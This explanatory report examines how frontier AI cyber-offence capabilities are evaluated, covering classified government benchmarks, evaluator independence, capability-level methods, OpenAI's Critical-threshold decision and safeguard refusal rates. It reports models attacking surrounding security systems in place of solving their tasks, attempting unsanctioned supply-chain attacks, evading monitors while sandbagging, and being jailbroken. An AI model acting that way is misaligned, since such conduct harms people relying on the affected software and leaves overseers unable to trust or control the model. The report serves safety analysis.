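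Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and that the framework for developers is unpublished, though not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even those companies couldn't photograph the final document when officials presented it, and that the document contained no process for reporting incidents publicly.

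Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, but much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) reported that the secrecy led to a lawsuit against federal agencies in September.

It makes sense to classify some of the tests, because the NSA could then use flaws and attack methods that it can't reveal, and developers couldn't train models on the answers. But the public can't rerun a classified test or audit its transcripts. Outsiders could try to check a result with different challenges, but that wouldn't help much if the government doesn't publish the result. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to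 the government. Publishing the framework would be less risky than publishing the challenges, and would at least show which companies' models the rules cover and what happens to a model that crosses the threshold.

### Should evaluators work closely with developers?

The best argument for close cooperation with developers is that evaluators without it can badly underestimate what AI can do. In Lee and Brumley's main set-up, no public model could take full control of the target, but Mythos Preview, a next-generation model they had special access to, could do so for almost half of the flaws. Evaluators with such access can also test a model without its safeguards and report a danger before release, when the developer can still respond.

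Developers can catch mistakes too. They know how to run their models well, and some keep their own records of outside tests, which is how Anthropic found the containment incidents.

The argument against calling these evaluators independent is that the developer can control almost everything an outsider would need to check the result. It may choose the evaluator, the model version, the time allowed and which findings appear in the system card. An evaluator that wants to test the next model has a reason to accept these conditions. Short deadlines are a particular problem because they leave less time to check the test environment.

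Evaluators need access to the model, but they don't have to let the developer control what they publish. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, then disclosed the router error that made its headline result less impressive. Commercial evaluators could ask for the same freedom in their contracts and tell readers whether they got it.

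## What does a score say about the danger a model poses?

A score describes only what a model did in a test, even if outsiders have confirmed it. Judging the danger also requires knowing who would use the model and against what, how far its safeguards would hold them back, and whether the target's defenders would stop the attack. A model that solves every challenge in a suite could add little danger if no attacker can use that ability. An attacker with many poorly defended targets can keep trying, so even a model that fails nine runs out of ten could be dangerous.

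### From results to a level of capability

Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes how to turn evaluation results into a capability level. The evaluator groups the challenges by difficulty, runs each one several times and plots the success rate for each group. The success rate usually starts near 100% on easy challenges and falls close to zero on the hardest. The evaluator also chooses a cut-off in advance, such as 10%. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to that cut-off.

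A cut-off as low as 10% makes sense for attackers who can easily retry, but the choice of cut-off has a large effect on the result. Irregular's September results on FrontierCyber illustrate this, although the method is meant for one capability at a time and FrontierCyber mixes several. The table shows the hardest band in which each model's success rate reached the cut-off.

| Cut-off | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
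|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hard | Hard |
| 20% | Below Easy | Hard |
| 50% | Below Easy | Easy |

With a cut-off of 10%, the two models get the same level, although Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges. With a cut-off of 35%, the method produces no clear level, because Astra passed on Easy and Hard challenges but not on Medium ones. Irregular accepts that a single number loses information but argues that decision-makers often need one anyway. Giving them the whole curve as well would be safer.

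### From a level to a threat

Irregular describes each threat as a list of alternative sets of minimum capabilities. A model poses the threat if it meets every minimum in at least one set S:

cᵢ ≥ mᵢ for every capability i in S

Here cᵢ is the model's level in capability i, and mᵢ is the minimum level the attack needs. Irregular's example is an AI agent that attacks large corporate networks by itself. A model that can only write targeted phishing emails doesn't pose this threat. If it also gains basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines, the risk rises sharply. A modest gain that meets the attack's last unmet minimum can therefore matter more than a large gain in another skill.

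The rule works only if a model with all the necessary skills can also combine them. GLM-5.2's results give reason to doubt this, since it did well on Irregular's atomic challenges but completed none of the long scenarios. An evaluator could address this by including a separate minimum for orchestration in every set.

Irregular leaves the threats to later work and advises each organisation to define its own. Its method also excludes tests of whether users can get round a model's safeguards. A level derived this way is therefore an input to a risk assessment, most of which still has to be done.

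### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes part of the threat in its definition of the Critical threshold. A model meets the threshold if, without human guidance, it can exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" or carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August 2026, early results meant the company could no longer rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. That possibility was enough for OpenAI to pause internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and to monitor every use of the model as an agent. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. It released the model two days later.

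Most of the published evidence came from OpenAI's own tests:

| Evidence | Origin of the test | Who ran it | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Public | OpenAI | 100% |
| ExploitBench with 20 recent flaws | OpenAI | OpenAI | Far more full exploits than Sol, and two zero-days used along the way |
| SRE-Bench, on working out how 262 compiled programs operate | Public | OpenAI | 99.2% solved within four attempts, against 68.7% for Sol |
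| Sandbox Bench, on software components such as file parsers | OpenAI | OpenAI | 10 of 22 solved, against 1 for Sol |
| Expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI | OpenAI | Working exploits for both |
| FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and atomic challenges | Irregular | Irregular | Large gains over Sol on the first two, but no success against fully hardened targets |

Irregular is the only outside evaluator that OpenAI names in its account of Astra's cyber capabilities. Irregular's results support the general claim that Astra is much better than Sol at finding and exploiting flaws. The claim about hardened systems depends on OpenAI's expert-led tests, not on Irregular's results.

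Those tests fit the wording of the zero-day condition fairly well. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra produced its operating-system exploit within 12 hours. Still, a browser and an operating system are only two targets, and the condition requires "many" without giving a number. Sandbox Bench adds some breadth, because all but one of its flaws were zero-days, but its targets are separate components rather than complete hardened systems.

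AISI later provided better evidence for the complete-attack condition. Astra was given only an objective and took over Zero Energy's research domain in every completed run, although a misconfigured router helped and nobody was responding to alerts.

OpenAI also considered what a malicious user might do with such a model. In its worst scenarios, an exploit spreads by itself through widely used software, an attack disrupts industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, or an intrusion into international finance costs billions of dollars. None of its automated benchmarks involves attacking a power plant or a bank, so relating the scores to these scenarios requires judgement.

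### Does Irregular's conclusion contradict OpenAI's?

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI reported successful attacks on two hardened targets. These statements can both be true because the targets were different and OpenAI gave Astra more resources. A success proves more than a failure, since a failure may only mean that the conditions were wrong.

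The word "many" makes the two conclusions harder to reconcile. If Astra could break into most hardened systems, Irregular would probably have seen it do so at least once, unless Irregular tested it on very few. Irregular doesn't say how many it used or define "fully hardened". Still, its result is a reason to doubt that Astra can break into a wide range of hardened systems, at least with ordinary resources.

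OpenAI's decision is still defensible as a precaution. Wrongly treating Astra as Critical would delay its release and block some legitimate users' work, whereas wrongly keeping it in the lower category could have led OpenAI to release it with weaker protection. Irregular's warning also doesn't depend on hardened targets, since an attacker can do serious damage to ordinary systems.

### The same capability with different safeguards

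Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks more requests in dangerous fields, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. A capability test run with safeguards off would give both the same score, but a criminal can do less with Fable.

The scores did influence how strict Fable's safeguards are. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its filters would block some harmless work. Outside tests can inform such choices too. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported results on Irregular's CyScenarioBench and AISI's ranges alongside its own benchmarks. Anthropic found that Opus 5 had improved at identifying flaws but was well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

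OpenAI has measured how much its safeguards hold back. Daybreak Blue is its programme for verified defenders, who face fewer restrictions.

| Share of requests that Astra completed | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attack testing | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The gap is very large, but it applies to people who ask directly. Attackers also use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. An attacker who can rephrase and retry may need only one success, so refusing 91.5% of requests doesn't remove 91.5% of the risk. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, then added protections against them.

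Capability scores also don't measure whether a model would attack something without being asked. OpenAI set up tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult exploit challenge. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that in simulations Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two organisations tested different situations, so both findings may be right, and good behaviour in one situation is evidently weak evidence of good behaviour in another.

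### The case that cyber evaluations miss real-world risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argued that researchers were treating success on benchmarks as direct evidence of danger. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and how much harm it will cause. A benchmark identifies a hazard and gives some information about its frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works.

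How often attacks happen also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, expect adoption to depend on whether the tool cuts costs, reaches more victims, needs little expertise and avoids existing defences. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets more people attack.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda give two examples of research that was ahead of real attacks. ChatGPT could write fluent phishing emails from late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. Another monitoring group saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Writing the emails was probably never the main obstacle to phishing. The second case is adversarial examples, which are inputs subtly altered to fool an AI system. More than 7,700 papers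 citing one famous study discuss them in image recognition, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals using the mathematical methods from this research to cause harm in a working system.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's case study looks at chat assistants that help an attacker with small technical tasks. They wrote 100 questions in neutral language, without stating a malicious purpose, and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with 90–99% of the requests and answered 33–55% correctly. Despite the high compliance rates, the researchers rated the risk as moderate, because the assistants sped up known techniques but didn't greatly cut costs, allow attacks on a much larger scale or let complete novices carry out a whole attack.

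That rating is a judgement, because the framework has no formula for combining its factors. The questions also covered only part of an attack. None dealt with getting into a network or moving between machines.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda want researchers to consider whether attackers would use a model, and what harm that could cause, before building a test. They recommend modelling documented attacks, comparing AI with the tools attackers already have, reporting costs and working more closely with security companies. They say researchers who don't want to do this should state that their results measure only capability.

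They also consider the objection that broad testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection has gained force since then. In August 2026, preliminary results gave OpenAI an early warning that prompted it to tighten its controls on Astra before the public could use it.

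### What later tests have changed

The premise that tests are poor stand-ins for real attacks has weakened the most. FrontierCyber uses current products, and Zero Energy is a defended network with no deliberately planted way in. Succeeding on either is much closer to the harm people worry about than solving a contest puzzle.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote that building AI agents for hacking often took custom software and immense skill. OpenAI's experts used the company's standard coding harness and little more than an initial prompt. AISI's median cost for taking over Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. By Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criteria, low cost and ease of use make adoption more likely. But both organisations had access that ordinary customers don't get, so the barrier has partly moved from building the agent to getting past the safeguards.

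Tests can't show whether attackers will adopt the models. That requires evidence from real incidents, and the paper's phishing figures end in 2024 and concern email writing, not agents that break into networks. The moderate rating for chat assistants doesn't apply to such agents. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expected more automation to raise the risk.

Their central claim, that capability alone doesn't determine risk, has held up well, as Fable and Mythos demonstrate. Evaluators have also followed some of the advice, and Irregular and AISI, for example, now report costs. But few evaluations compare models with existing tools. Irregular's report on Astra still doesn't, so readers can't tell how much Astra adds to what a skilled attacker could already do.

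### Why a score can overstate the danger

A score can overstate the danger a model poses, most obviously because the test may have no defenders. AISI's earlier ranges had none, so it said it couldn't tell whether Claude Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Those ranges also gave models network access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

Evaluators sometimes switch off a target's protections as well, as Irregular did with the browser sandbox in one of Astra's FrontierCyber challenges.

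A test run without the model's safeguards overstates what a typical customer can do. It better reflects what someone could do with a working jailbreak, trusted access or a stolen copy of the model.

### Why a score can understate the danger

A model can score below its ability if it is given too few tokens, as happened in AISI's study of seven models on its ranges. A weak harness can also lower the score, and a determined attacker may build a better one than the evaluator did.

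Most tests also leave out a human partner. OpenAI notes that in ordinary AI-assisted research, a person suggests where to look and keeps the model away from dead ends. Its experts deliberately withheld that help from Astra. When AISI used AI models to look for security mistakes in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. This was one short exercise without a measured success rate, so it suggests that people help but can't show how much.

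A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to sandbag, the model could evade the company's monitors. This makes a low score from a very capable model less reassuring, though it isn't evidence that Astra held back in its cyber tests.

These errors may not cancel out, because their size depends on the attacker. The test's lack of defenders hardly matters for a criminal who targets small firms with little security, and a low success rate may be good enough for that criminal. A government agency attacking a power grid would face serious defences, but it would also bring experts, money and its own software. A test that is roughly right about the danger a model poses in the criminal's hands could therefore greatly overstate or understate the danger in the agency's.

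The danger can also grow after the test. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind closed ones, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards. A closed model's score is therefore a rough guide to what attackers may soon be able to run without a developer watching. But AISI warns that the past lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.
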